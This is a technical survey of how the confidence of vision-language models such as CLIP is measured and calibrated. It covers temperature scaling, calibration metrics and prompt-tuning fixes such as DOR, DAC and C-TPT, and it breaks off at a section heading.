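# Uncertainty quantification for vision-language models in classification, question answering and captioning

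## How a vision-language model's confidence is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that processes images and text together. VLMs label photographs, answer questions about them and describe them, but they often assign high probability to wrong outputs. Uncertainty quantification gives each output a confidence, a number that should reflect how likely the output is to be right. A hospital could use this number to refer doubtful scans to a physician. Confidence is useful only if it tracks the model's actual errors, and much of the work in this field is checking whether it does.

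VLMs come in two designs. A dual-encoder model has one network for images and one for texts. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a vector that represents that input, and the model scores how well the two embeddings match. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the best-known example, CLIP, on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. A generative VLM writes text about an image. Usually, as *FUSE* (2026) describes, an encoder turns the image and the user's text into embeddings, and a large language model uses them to write a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

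Classification means choosing a label for an image from a fixed list, often with a dual-encoder model. Visual question answering means answering a question about an image, such as how many people are sitting in a boat, and captioning means describing the image in a sentence or more. These two tasks mostly use generative VLMs.

### From similarity to probability

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of N matching image-text pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity between the two embeddings of each matching pair and lowered it for the N² − N wrong pairings in the batch. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To classify an image, a user puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP compares the image's embedding with each sentence's. Researchers call this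 zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the task.

Suppose that a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with "dog", 0.27 with "wolf" and 0.25 with "fox". CLIP multiplies these by 100, which gives 30, 27 and 25. Such raw class scores are logits. A function called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

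The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "dog" has a weight of 1, "wolf" has a weight of exp(−3), or 0.050, and "fox" has a weight of exp(−5), or 0.007. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.057 gives about 95% for "dog", 5% for "wolf" and under 1% for "fox".

The multiplier largely determines how far apart the probabilities are. Without it, the same similarities would give 34%, 33% and 33%. CLIP learned its multiplier during training, but Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) reports that the multiplier ended up exactly at the cap in every CLIP model in its study. The sharpness of CLIP's probabilities therefore depends partly on a limit that was set to keep training stable and has no direct connection with error rates.

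Confidence also depends on the list of labels. Adding a fourth label with a similarity of 0.30 would cut "dog" from 95% to 49%, and if the photograph showed a cat, the probabilities of the three original labels would still add up to 100%. Some other dual-encoder models avoid this competition between labels. SigLIP, for example, scores each image-text pair independently, so its score measures how well that pair matches. According to *Language as a Label* (2025), a single rescaling brings the confidence of CLIP-type models closer to their accuracy but works less well for SigLIP because it scores pairs independently.

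### Temperature scaling

If CLIP multiplied the three similarities by 50, the logits would be 15, 13.5 and 12.5, and the probabilities would be about 77%, 17% and 6%. "Dog" would still be the most likely class, but with less confidence. Halving the multiplier is the same as dividing CLIP's usual logits by 2, and this divisor is called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "dog" above 99%. A very high temperature would move all three probabilities towards one third.

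Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, turned this into a method for correcting a trained classifier. They keep the network fixed, run it on labelled images not used in training, and choose the single temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log p(true label). A confident error adds a lot to this average, so a model that makes many of them gets a temperature above 1. Accuracy stays the same because dividing all logits by one positive number does not change which is largest.

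Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes a predicted label. They also proved that a higher temperature always raises a classifier's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the classes. Their analysis also shows that if the model makes no mistakes on the labelled images, the best-fitting temperature is zero, and every later prediction gets 100% confidence. This can easily happen when the set of labelled images is small.

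### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 predictions with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. To put a number on the disagreement, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its size. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

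ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N the number overall.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If 48 of the first group (80%) and 28 of the second (70%) are correct, the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group and underconfident by 10 in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 10% = 10%. Mean confidence (78%) and overall accuracy (76%) differ by only 2 points, so comparing those two averages would miss most of the miscalibration.

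If a model with 76% accuracy assigns 76% confidence to every prediction, all predictions fall into one bin, confidence equals accuracy, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet the confidence score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this case and therefore reports a second measure alongside ECE.

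The second measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026), so guessing scores 50%. The original model's 76 right and 24 wrong answers form 1,824 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 576 pairs and ties in 912, so the AUROC is 57%. When every answer gets 76% confidence, all pairs tie and the AUROC is 50%.

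The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and separation. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into a calibration term, a resolution term (how far the groups differ in accuracy), and a term fixed by overall accuracy. The table applies all three measures to the same 100 predictions. Its middle row shows the model after a correction that replaces 90% with 80% and 60% with 70%.

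| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 60 predictions, 60% to 40 | 10% | 0.190 | 57% |
| 80% to 60 predictions, 70% to 40 | 0% | 0.180 | 57% |
| 76% to all 100 | 0% | 0.182 | 50% |

The constant score has a better ECE and Brier score than the original model, but it can't be used to find errors. A model can also rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gave all 76 right answers 99% confidence and all 24 wrong ones 98%, its AUROC would be perfect, but its ECE would be about 23% with both values in one bin. Selective prediction, in which a program answers only when confidence passes a threshold, depends mainly on the ranking, while a doctor who reads "90%" off a screen needs such answers to be right about 90% of the time. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one. Its measure is coverage, how often the set contains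 the true label.

ECE also has technical defects. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that binning can only lower the measured error, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. If both groups in the example had shared one bin, the ECE would have been 2% instead of 10%. Very narrow bins, however, hold too few predictions to estimate accuracy reliably. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes how a small change in confidence can change the ECE sharply. If one right and one wrong answer each have 50% confidence, the ECE is zero. Raising the right answer's confidence to 51% and lowering the wrong one's to 49% is a slight improvement, but the ECE without binning rises to 49%. Small differences in ECE between two methods therefore mean little if they were measured with different bins.

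CLIP's calibration varies by dataset. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found zero-shot CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) found CLIP underconfident on the object photographs of Caltech101, with an ECE of 5.07%. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) reported a lower ECE on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after sharpening CLIP's probabilities with a temperature near 0.5.

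Temperature scaling can remove much of this kind of error when the labelled images used to fit the temperature resemble those the model is later used on. Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. However, the correction transfers poorly to other classes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, adapted CLIP by prompt tuning, which learns a few text-prompt vectors and leaves the model's weights fixed. They then fitted a temperature on the classes used in tuning (the base classes). ECE fell from 4.82% to 1.94% on the base classes but rose from 1.59% to 3.90% on the classes left out of tuning (the new classes).

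### Where a generative model's confidence comes from

A generative VLM has no fixed list of labels, but its confidence can be calculated from the probability of each token it generates. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compares several ways of combining these probabilities into one number. The simplest is to multiply them, but this penalises longer answers. Three tokens at 95% each give 86%, while twenty give 36%. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. Both methods require access to these probabilities, and some commercial models return only text.

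Measuring agreement among samples requires only the model's text output. The user asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and takes the share of answers that match the most common one. If seven of ten answers are "red", the score is 70%. Ten samples require ten runs and still give a coarse score, which can only change in steps of ten points. The score can also fail on ambiguous images. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports that when the model's internal representation of an ambiguous image strongly favours one reading, the samples come out nearly identical. The answers varied again when the model was given slightly altered copies of the image.

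The third source is stated confidence, which the model writes out in words or numbers when prompted. It takes little computation and is easy to read, but is often much too high. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested it on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions about images from many academic subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 65.0% correctly with an ECE of 32.1%. OpenAI's o3, which can work with the image during its reasoning, reached 73.7% with an ECE of 4.7%, so stated confidence is not inherently badly calibrated. A related technique is to ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability of the token "yes" relative to "no", which again requires token probabilities.

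Welch and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on four datasets, with and without a prompt to reason step by step before answering. Without reasoning, token probabilities were often the best score for ranking right answers above wrong ones. With reasoning, they ranked answers less well, even on tasks where accuracy improved, while agreement among samples remained reliable. Welch and colleagues favour the explanation that the reasoning has usually reached a conclusion before the answer begins, which makes the answer's tokens easy to predict from the preceding text, whether or not that text matches the image. In one example, the correct length was 2 inches, but the probability of the wrong answer, 3 inches, rose as the reasoning approached that answer.

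### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Low confidence can have different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input. *UnGAP* (2026), a study of cracks in photographs, gives poor lighting as an example. If a dark line could be a crack or a shadow, even a better model would have low confidence. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. *Rethinking Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty for Active Open-Set Annotation* (2025) gives the example of a dog and wolf classifier that is shown a bulldog unlike any dog in its training set. The photograph may be clear, and training on more such dogs would remove the uncertainty.

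Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities. One popular formula for epistemic uncertainty gives only an estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that estimate can be far off. A score labelled "epistemic" therefore still needs to be checked against the model's actual errors.

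Where an image has several right answers, Liu, Wang and He (2025), in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, draw the line differently. They count doubt among valid answers as aleatoric and doubt between right and wrong answers as epistemic, with the relation

total entropy = epistemic entropy + P(correct) × aleatoric entropy

Total entropy can be a poor guide to error when an image has more than one true description. For example, given two true descriptions and two false ones, one model might split its probability evenly between the two true ones, and another between a true one and a false one. Both have a total entropy of one bit, but the first model is never wrong and the second is wrong half the time. Separating the entropy due to multiple true descriptions from the entropy due to possible error requires knowing which descriptions are true, and a user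 doesn't know that.

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o 1,000 of these four-way questions from each of two datasets. On one dataset, the probability from a single prompt gave an AUROC of 73.5%. Averaging over ten rephrased prompts raised it to 77.6%, whereas ten repetitions of the same prompt gave 72.3%. Some of the model's apparent uncertainty about the image is sensitivity to how the question is worded.

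### Why captions are harder to score

Both problems are worse for captions. A photograph of a dog on a beach has many correct descriptions, which differ in wording and in what they mention, so even an excellent model gives each one a low probability. *CUSP* (2026) notes that in long outputs generally, different wordings often carry the same meaning, and the spread of token probabilities does not track uncertainty about that meaning. Samples must therefore be grouped by meaning before counting how many agree.

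A caption can also be partly wrong. Suppose a model writes "A brown dog catches a red frisbee on a beach", but the frisbee is blue. If the model gave "red" a probability of 40% and each of the other nine words 99%, the product of the probabilities is 37% and their geometric mean is about 90%. The product makes the whole caption look doubtful, while the mean hides the error. Neither shows that the colour is the problem, but the probability of "red" does.

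ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all require each output to be marked right or wrong, but there is no obvious answer for a caption that is only partly true. Marking it wrong treats it the same as a description of an invented scene, while marking it right ignores a false statement. Requiring every claim to be true also penalizes detail. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, a caption with two claims is entirely true 90% of the time, and one with ten claims only 60%. Judging each claim separately avoids this, but a person or another model must then split the caption into claims and check each one against the image, and any mistakes they make affect the measured error rate.

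## Dynamic Outlier Regularization: tuning CLIP without overconfidence on new classes

*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) introduced CoOp (Context Optimization), an early form of prompt tuning. Instead of the words "a photo of a", CoOp puts M learned vectors in front of each class name, so the text encoder receives

[v₁, v₂, …, v_M, class name]

The vectors are the same for every class. Training adjusts them to minimise the cross-entropy (another name for the negative log-likelihood) over a small set of labelled images. One or two images per class can be enough to beat a hand-written prompt. (Some later methods tune the vectors on a single unlabelled test image instead.)

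Since the class name is still ordinary text, a user can also put the tuned vectors in front of the name of a class that had no training images, but this often works poorly. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CoOp overfits the classes in its training set and does not generalise to other classes of the same dataset. Researchers therefore use a base-to-new test, in which they tune on half of a dataset's classes, called the base classes, and measure the result on both halves.

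Wang, Li and Wei (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, ran this test on 11 datasets. These cover everyday objects (ImageNet and Caltech101), pets, cars, flowers, food, aircraft, scenes (SUN397), textures (DTD), satellite images (EuroSAT) and human actions (UCF101). They used CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder and 16 labelled images per base class. The table gives averages over all datasets and three runs. KgCoOp is a variant of CoOp that keeps the text embeddings close to their original positions.

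| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | New accuracy | New ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.49% | 3.58% | 74.32% | 4.61% |
| CoOp | 82.97% | 3.07% | 61.74% | 14.58% |
| KgCoOp | 82.29% | 5.82% | 72.21% | 4.48% |

CoOp is slightly better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on base classes, but its calibration error on new classes is three times as large. New-class ECE varies widely between datasets. It reached 32.12% on aircraft and 26.49% on textures but was only 1.57% on pets, below zero-shot CLIP's 3.42%.

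### How CoOp becomes overconfident

CoOp leaves the image embeddings unchanged, so any change in confidence must come from the text embeddings. Training lowers cross-entropy by making each image more similar to its true class relative to the other classes. With the image embeddings fixed, it does this by pushing the text embeddings of different classes apart. Wang, Li and Wei measured this spread as the average distance from each text embedding to its nearest neighbours. On UCF101, CoOp raised it well above the zero-shot level. The spread also increased among the new classes, whose names follow the same learned vectors in the prompt.

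When the texts are further apart, an image tends to match one of them much better than the rest. On DTD, the gap between the highest logit and the average of the others widened for both base and new classes, and a wider gap means higher confidence. Wang, Li and Wei also proved a simple version of this relationship, in which two logits are independent draws from the same normal distribution and the expected confidence rises with that distribution's standard deviation.

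Higher confidence does no harm if accuracy rises with it, as it did on base classes, by 13.5 percentage points. On new classes, Wang, Li and Wei describe accuracy as nearly unchanged, but in their results CoOp lowered it from 74.32% to 61.74%. A model's mean confidence cannot differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE, so on new classes zero-shot CLIP's mean confidence was at least 69.7% and CoOp's was at most 76.3%. Tuning therefore raised mean confidence by at most 6.6 points, while accuracy fell by 12.6. The spreading of the text embeddings may well have caused both changes, but the loss of accuracy contributed more to the overconfidence than the rise in confidence did.

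### Why KgCoOp has the opposite fault

*Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (2023) proposed KgCoOp to improve accuracy on new classes. It adds a penalty for moving the text embeddings of the base classes away from those of a hand-written prompt:

L = L_CE + λ × [1 − (1/C) Σ_c sim(tuned text c, original text c)]

where L_CE is the cross-entropy, C is the number of base classes, sim is cosine similarity and λ is 8.0. The formula in Wang, Li and Wei has a sign slip. It adds the similarity to a loss that training minimises, which would drive the embeddings apart. The penalty has to reward similarity, and Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, accordingly describe KgCoOp as minimising the distance between the learned and hand-written embeddings.

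This penalty limits how far the logits can spread, so confidence stays closer to the zero-shot level. That suits the new classes, where accuracy is only two points lower than before tuning. On base classes, accuracy rises by almost 13 points but confidence rises less, so the model is underconfident. Wang, Li and Wei overstate slightly when they say that KgCoOp preserves the confidence of zero-shot CLIP. By the same arithmetic as before, KgCoOp's mean confidence on base classes was at least 76.5%, against at most 73.1% for zero-shot CLIP.

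Another group's results fit this account. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* measured ECE on the CIFAR-100 classes used in training. After ordinary tuning, ECE was 1.93% for CoOp and 7.83% for KgCoOp. When many clients tuned the prompts on their own data and a server averaged the results, ECE rose to 9.27% and 11.20%.

### Holding other words in place

Wang, Li and Wei's Dynamic Outlier Regularization (DOR) applies a penalty like KgCoOp's to words outside the task. The learned vectors precede every class name, so keeping the embeddings of many unrelated words in place should also limit how far the embeddings of new classes move. The penalty leaves the embeddings of the base classes free to move.

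The words come from WordNet, a lexical database with more than 150,000 English words. DOR first removes the base classes from WordNet's nouns. It then uses zero-shot CLIP to compute each remaining noun's average similarity to the base classes and keeps the 5,000 most similar. For the aircraft dataset these include "airliner" and "jetliner", and for pets "spaniel" and "bulldog". The list for human actions includes "weightlifting" and "batting", but also less sensible choices such as "going" and "near_thing".

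At each training step DOR draws a random batch of B of these nouns and computes

L_DOR = 1 − (1/B) Σ_b sim(tuned text of noun b, original text of noun b)

The full loss is L_CE + λ L_DOR, with λ set to 8.0 for CoOp and 2.0 for other tuning methods. L_DOR is zero if tuning has not changed any noun's text embedding.

Two further experiments support the choice of outside words. In the first, Wang, Li and Wei compared the direction in which each penalty pushes the prompt vectors with that of the cross-entropy. The penalties of KgCoOp and two similar methods mostly opposed the cross-entropy, while DOR's was close to neutral. In the second, they gradually replaced the base classes in KgCoOp's penalty with WordNet nouns. As the share of nouns increased, calibration improved on base classes and hardly changed on new classes.

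### Whether DOR removes the trade-off

Wang, Li and Wei added DOR to nine tuning methods. Among these, CoCoOp generates an extra prompt vector from each image, and MaPLe also learns vectors for the image encoder. The rest are other prompt-tuning variants, several of which already include a penalty to protect new classes.

| Tuning method | Base ECE, alone | Base ECE, with DOR | New ECE, alone | New ECE, with DOR |
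|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 3.07% | 2.67% | 14.58% | 6.49% |
| CoCoOp | 3.60% | 4.22% | 6.14% | 4.02% |
| MaPLe | 2.75% | 2.83% | 5.46% | 4.44% |
| DEPT | 6.04% | 7.67% | 14.58% | 7.50% |
| KgCoOp | 5.82% | 6.07% | 4.48% | 3.99% |
| TCP | 4.71% | 4.79% | 4.07% | 3.80% |
| PromptSRC | 3.75% | 3.88% | 4.15% | 3.80% |
| CoPrompt | 2.56% | 2.96% | 5.96% | 4.69% |
| PromptKD | 4.73% | 4.81% | 4.38% | 3.66% |

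With DOR, ECE on new classes fell for all nine methods, but ECE on base classes fell only for CoOp and rose for the other eight. Most of these increases are too small to matter, since the paper's results for MaPLe with DOR range from 2.83% to 3.06% across experiments. The increases for CoCoOp and DEPT are larger. The claim that DOR breaks the trade-off is therefore too strong, although the gains on new classes are usually much bigger than the losses on base classes. The paper labels its combined scores harmonic means, but they are arithmetic means of base-class and new-class ECE, so a large gain on new classes can hide a loss on base classes.

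Even for CoOp, the results are mixed. Base-class ECE rose on six of the 11 datasets, including flowers (2.38% to 4.90%) and cars (2.59% to 4.20%), but the average fell because of large improvements on scenes, aircraft, actions and food. New-class ECE improved on every dataset except pets, though aircraft remained badly calibrated at 21.21%. KgCoOp's penalty still gives CoOp a lower new-class ECE than DOR does (4.48% against 6.49%), so a user who cares mainly about new classes might prefer it.

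DOR also recovers much of the new-class accuracy that CoOp loses, raising it from 61.74% to 72.01% while base-class accuracy stays at about 83%. The higher accuracy probably explains a good part of the improvement in calibration, because an overconfident model's confidence needs less correction when the model makes fewer mistakes.

DOR depends on zero-shot CLIP being well calibrated. This is mostly true on the 11 datasets, though zero-shot ECE on satellite images is 8.35% for base classes and 9.12% for new classes. Zero-shot CLIP is poorly calibrated on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, with an ECE of 29.80% on base classes and 15.27% on new classes. DOR cut CoOp's new-class ECE there from 61.28% to 14.99%, but that is still only about the zero-shot level.

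### The choice of words, and shifted images

The choice of nouns turns out to matter less than the method's design suggests. Wang, Li and Wei compared several selections using CoOp:

| Words held in place | Base ECE | New ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.07% | 14.58% |
| Nouns most similar to the base classes | 2.68% | 7.09% |
| Random nouns | 2.80% | 7.33% |
| Nouns least similar to the base classes | 2.95% | 7.72% |
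| The actual new classes | 3.13% | 4.34% |

Random nouns gave nearly all of the benefit. Using the names of the new classes worked best for those classes, but Wang, Li and Wei treat this as an upper bound because a developer does not normally know those names during tuning. If a developer does know which labels will be added later, this result suggests including their names, which requires no extra images. The main results do not depend on WordNet containing the new classes, since new-class ECE was 6.77% with all of those classes removed from the pool.

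Other settings had effects of a similar size or larger. Ranking the nouns by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity lowered new-class ECE to 4.74%. Drawing words from CLIP's own vocabulary raised it to 8.43%. Changing the batch of nouns every 1,000 steps instead of every step raised it to 7.43%, apparently because the prompt vectors start to fit the particular nouns in the batch.

A separate experiment kept the classes the same and changed the images. Wang, Li and Wei tuned CLIP on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on four variants: a newly collected test set, sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (ImageNet-A). Average ECE on the variants was 4.79% for zero-shot CLIP, 7.18% for CoOp and 4.89% for CoOp with DOR. For MaPLe, DOR lowered the average from 5.23% to 4.58%. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* found a similar zero-shot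 average of 4.97% on the same four sets. ImageNet-A was the hardest for every model, and CoOp with DOR had an ECE of 11.07% there, against 8.34% for zero-shot CLIP. DOR made CoOp's calibration slightly worse on ordinary ImageNet photographs, raising ECE from 1.10% to 1.64%.

The same idea can work for methods that adapt the image side of CLIP. Wang, Li and Wei tested it on two such methods, using ImageNet photographs in place of nouns. Average new-class ECE on four datasets fell from 6.99% to 5.58% for one method and from 6.71% to 5.14% for the other, with almost no change on base classes.

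### Correcting the temperature after tuning

An older approach corrects the model's confidence after tuning, without changing the prompt. However, a single temperature fitted on base classes transfers poorly to new ones, and vice versa. In 2024 Wang and colleagues tuned CLIP with CoOp and obtained an ECE of 2.95% on base classes and 13.84% on new ones. Fitting a temperature on new-class images lowered the new-class ECE to 7.56% but raised the base-class ECE to 13.05%.

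Their alternative, Distance-Aware Calibration (DAC), sets a different temperature for each predicted class. It starts from the observation that after tuning, confidence is highest for new classes whose text embeddings are far from those of the base classes. For each new class c, DAC calculates a proximity

P(c) = exp(−average distance from c to its 5 nearest base classes)

once with the tuned text embeddings and once with the original ones. The ratio

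γ(c) = P_tuned(c) / P_original(c)

is below 1 if tuning has moved the class away from its neighbours. When the model predicts class c, DAC multiplies all the logits for that image by γ(c). For base classes γ is 1.

If tuning increases a class's average distance to its neighbours from 0.5 to 0.9, γ is exp(−0.4), or 0.67, equivalent to a temperature of about 1.5. With two possible labels and a logit gap of 3, confidence would fall from 95% to 88%. The predicted label stays the same, as with ordinary temperature scaling. DAC needs only the names of the new classes, not images of them.

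DAC lowered CoOp's new-class ECE from 13.84% to 7.00%, slightly below the ECE achieved with the temperature fitted on labelled new-class images. The effect was strongest where confidence was highest. On textures, CoOp's predictions with about 90% confidence were overconfident by 41.6 points, and DAC reduced this to 11.4. DAC helped less with methods that change the text embeddings less. MaPLe's ECE fell from 5.77% to 4.61%, but KgCoOp's only from 4.36% to 4.32%. DAC can also overcorrect. Ahamed and colleagues found that it raised the new-class ECE of MMRL, a more recent tuning method, from 3.72% to 4.95%.

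With CoOp, DAC and DOR perform about equally well on new-class ECE. DAC is simpler because it requires no retraining and leaves base classes unchanged, but it does not correct wrong predictions. DOR also raises new-class accuracy by ten points, which is a good reason to prefer it when retraining is possible.

### Margins and moments

In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) change the training loss differently. They regard tuned models as underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones, and add a loss term for each problem.

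The first term concerns the margin, the difference between the logit of the true class and the highest logit among the wrong classes:

m_i = z_i,true − max(z_i,wrong)

L_margin = −α × mean(m) + β × variance(m)

Minimising this raises the average margin in a training batch, which should correct underconfidence. It also makes the margins more even, which should prevent isolated spikes in confidence. The weights are α = 0.1 and β = 0.01.

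The margin term, used alone, can make the model more overconfident on new classes. The label is known during training, so the term widens the correct class's lead over the others. At test time the leading class also has a wider lead on new classes, where it is wrong more often, so the model becomes more confident in its mistakes.

The second term therefore limits how far tuning can change the text embeddings as a group. For the base classes in a batch, let μ be the mean of the tuned text embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how widely and in which directions they spread. With μ₀ and Σ₀ as the same quantities for the original embeddings,

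L_moment = ‖μ − μ₀‖² + ‖Σ − Σ₀‖²

where the second norm is the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. Each class can still move, provided that the centre and overall spread stay about the same. The full loss is L_CE + L_margin + 5 L_moment.

Sharifdeen and colleagues report that the margin term alone lowered MaPLe's average new-class ECE on ten datasets to 5.09%, but the ten values in that row average 6.15%, the same as for plain MaPLe. The term raised ECE on flowers from 11.67% to 15.76% and lowered it on satellite images from 11.68% to 6.01%. Adding moment matching lowered the average to 4.48%. Tying each text embedding directly to its original position was less effective, at 5.17%.

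Other experiments support the explanation more clearly. In a search over three datasets, tripling α with β fixed at 0.01 raised new-class ECE from 5.66% to 9.50%. In medical models, *MVC-Bench* (2026) found that the mean part of the margin term alone caused overconfidence and the variance part alone caused underconfidence, but using both lowered ECE.

Ahamed and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of Sharifdeen and colleagues, tested a similar pair of terms. One pushes each class's text embedding away from its closest neighbour, and the other penalises the squared angle between the tuned and original embeddings. With MaPLe, the first term alone lowered base-class ECE from 3.29% to 2.49% but raised new-class ECE from 6.18% to 6.80% and cut new-class accuracy by 3.6 points. The second alone lowered new-class ECE to 4.28% and left base-class ECE almost unchanged at 3.25%, which suggests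 that anchoring the base classes need not cause underconfidence if the anchoring is weak enough. KgCoOp's underconfidence may therefore be partly due to its large anchoring weight.

The next table shows how each correction changes CoOp's results, relative to the CoOp baseline reported in the same paper. The M-PFT figures cover 10 datasets, and the others cover 11.

| Correction | Base ECE | New ECE | New accuracy |
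|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 2.95% → 2.95% | 13.84% → 7.00% | unchanged |
| DOR | 3.07% → 2.67% | 14.58% → 6.49% | 61.74% → 72.01% |
| Margin and moments | 6.35% → 2.93% | 12.45% → 4.79% | 68.32% → 69.28% |
| M-PFT | 6.82% → 2.94% | 12.63% → 4.75% | 69.25% → 72.68% |

The two newest methods have the lowest ECE on new classes. Their gains on base classes look large partly because they start from a much worse calibrated version of CoOp than the one in the DOR paper. Sharifdeen and colleagues used a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Wang, Li and Wei, and their CoOp had a base-class ECE of 25.70% on aircraft, against 5.84% in the DOR experiments. Aircraft alone accounts for more than half of the difference between the two baselines. After correction, their average base-class ECE is 2.93%, about the same as plain CoOp's in the DOR paper. Sharifdeen and colleagues also chose their weights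 using both base-class and new-class results on three of the 11 datasets, so those three are not an independent test.

The improvements were smaller with other tuning methods. For MaPLe, the margin and moment terms reduced new-class ECE from 5.76% to 4.23%. For KgCoOp, they reduced new-class ECE from 3.71% to 3.33% and base-class ECE from 6.02% to 5.47%, so most of KgCoOp's underconfidence remained. Ahamed and colleagues made the broadest comparison, averaging over nine tuning methods. New-class ECE was 5.98% without correction, 4.70% with DAC, 4.21% with the margin and moment terms and 3.86% with M-PFT. On base classes, the margin and moment terms did slightly better than M-PFT (3.73% against 3.85%). Neither of the 2026 papers includes DOR in its comparisons, so it is unclear whether the newer losses are better or were only compared with weaker baselines.

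There is also no agreement on why base classes become underconfident. Wang, Li and Wei blame penalties such as KgCoOp's and find that cross-entropy alone spreads the text embeddings apart. Ahamed and colleagues argue that cross-entropy makes them cluster, which limits confidence. They derive a bound on the probabilities of two classes j and k whose text embeddings are an angle θ apart:

|log(p_j / p_k)| ≤ 2τ sin(θ/2)

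where τ is CLIP's multiplier. The bound is correct but very loose. With τ at 100, it would still allow a 95% to 5% split between two classes less than two degrees apart, so it cannot by itself explain ordinary underconfidence. Ahamed and colleagues also found only a weak correlation across datasets between the angles and ECE on base classes. Their better evidence is the experiment with MaPLe, in which pushing the text embeddings apart did improve base-class calibration.

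## C-TPT and its successors: calibrating prompts tuned on a single test image

Shu and colleagues introduced test-time prompt tuning (TPT) in 2022. It tunes a prompt using only the image that CLIP is about to classify, whereas CoOp needs labelled images. TPT tends to raise accuracy slightly but makes CLIP much more overconfident. Since 2024, researchers have proposed a series of methods to keep the accuracy gain without the overconfidence.

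Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, describe the procedure. TPT starts from an ordinary prompt such as "a photo of a" and produces 64 versions of the image, nearly all of them randomly altered. CLIP classifies each version, and TPT keeps the 10% of predictions with the lowest entropy. It averages these into one set of class probabilities p̄, then takes one gradient step on the prompt vectors to reduce the entropy

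L_TPT = −Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k

CLIP classifies the original image with the adjusted prompt, and the prompt returns to its starting point before the next image.

If the model predicts different classes for the altered copies, their average prediction is spread out, so lowering its entropy pushes the model towards one consistent answer. But the loss contains no label, so it can fall whether or not that answer is right. With two classes, for example, moving the average from 70/30 to 90/10 cuts the entropy from 0.61 to 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), even if the favoured class is wrong. In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that entropy fell by 0.50 on average for images that the model classified correctly and by 0.44 for those it got wrong. On the texture photographs of DTD, wrong predictions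 had an average confidence of 60.9% after tuning.

*C-TPT* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested TPT on the same 11 datasets as the DOR experiments, with the same ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. TPT raised average accuracy from 63.7% to 65.0%, but it also raised average ECE from 4.43% to 11.6%. ECE rose most on textures (8.50% to 21.2%) and satellite images (7.40% to 21.5%).

### Templates with the same accuracy but different calibration

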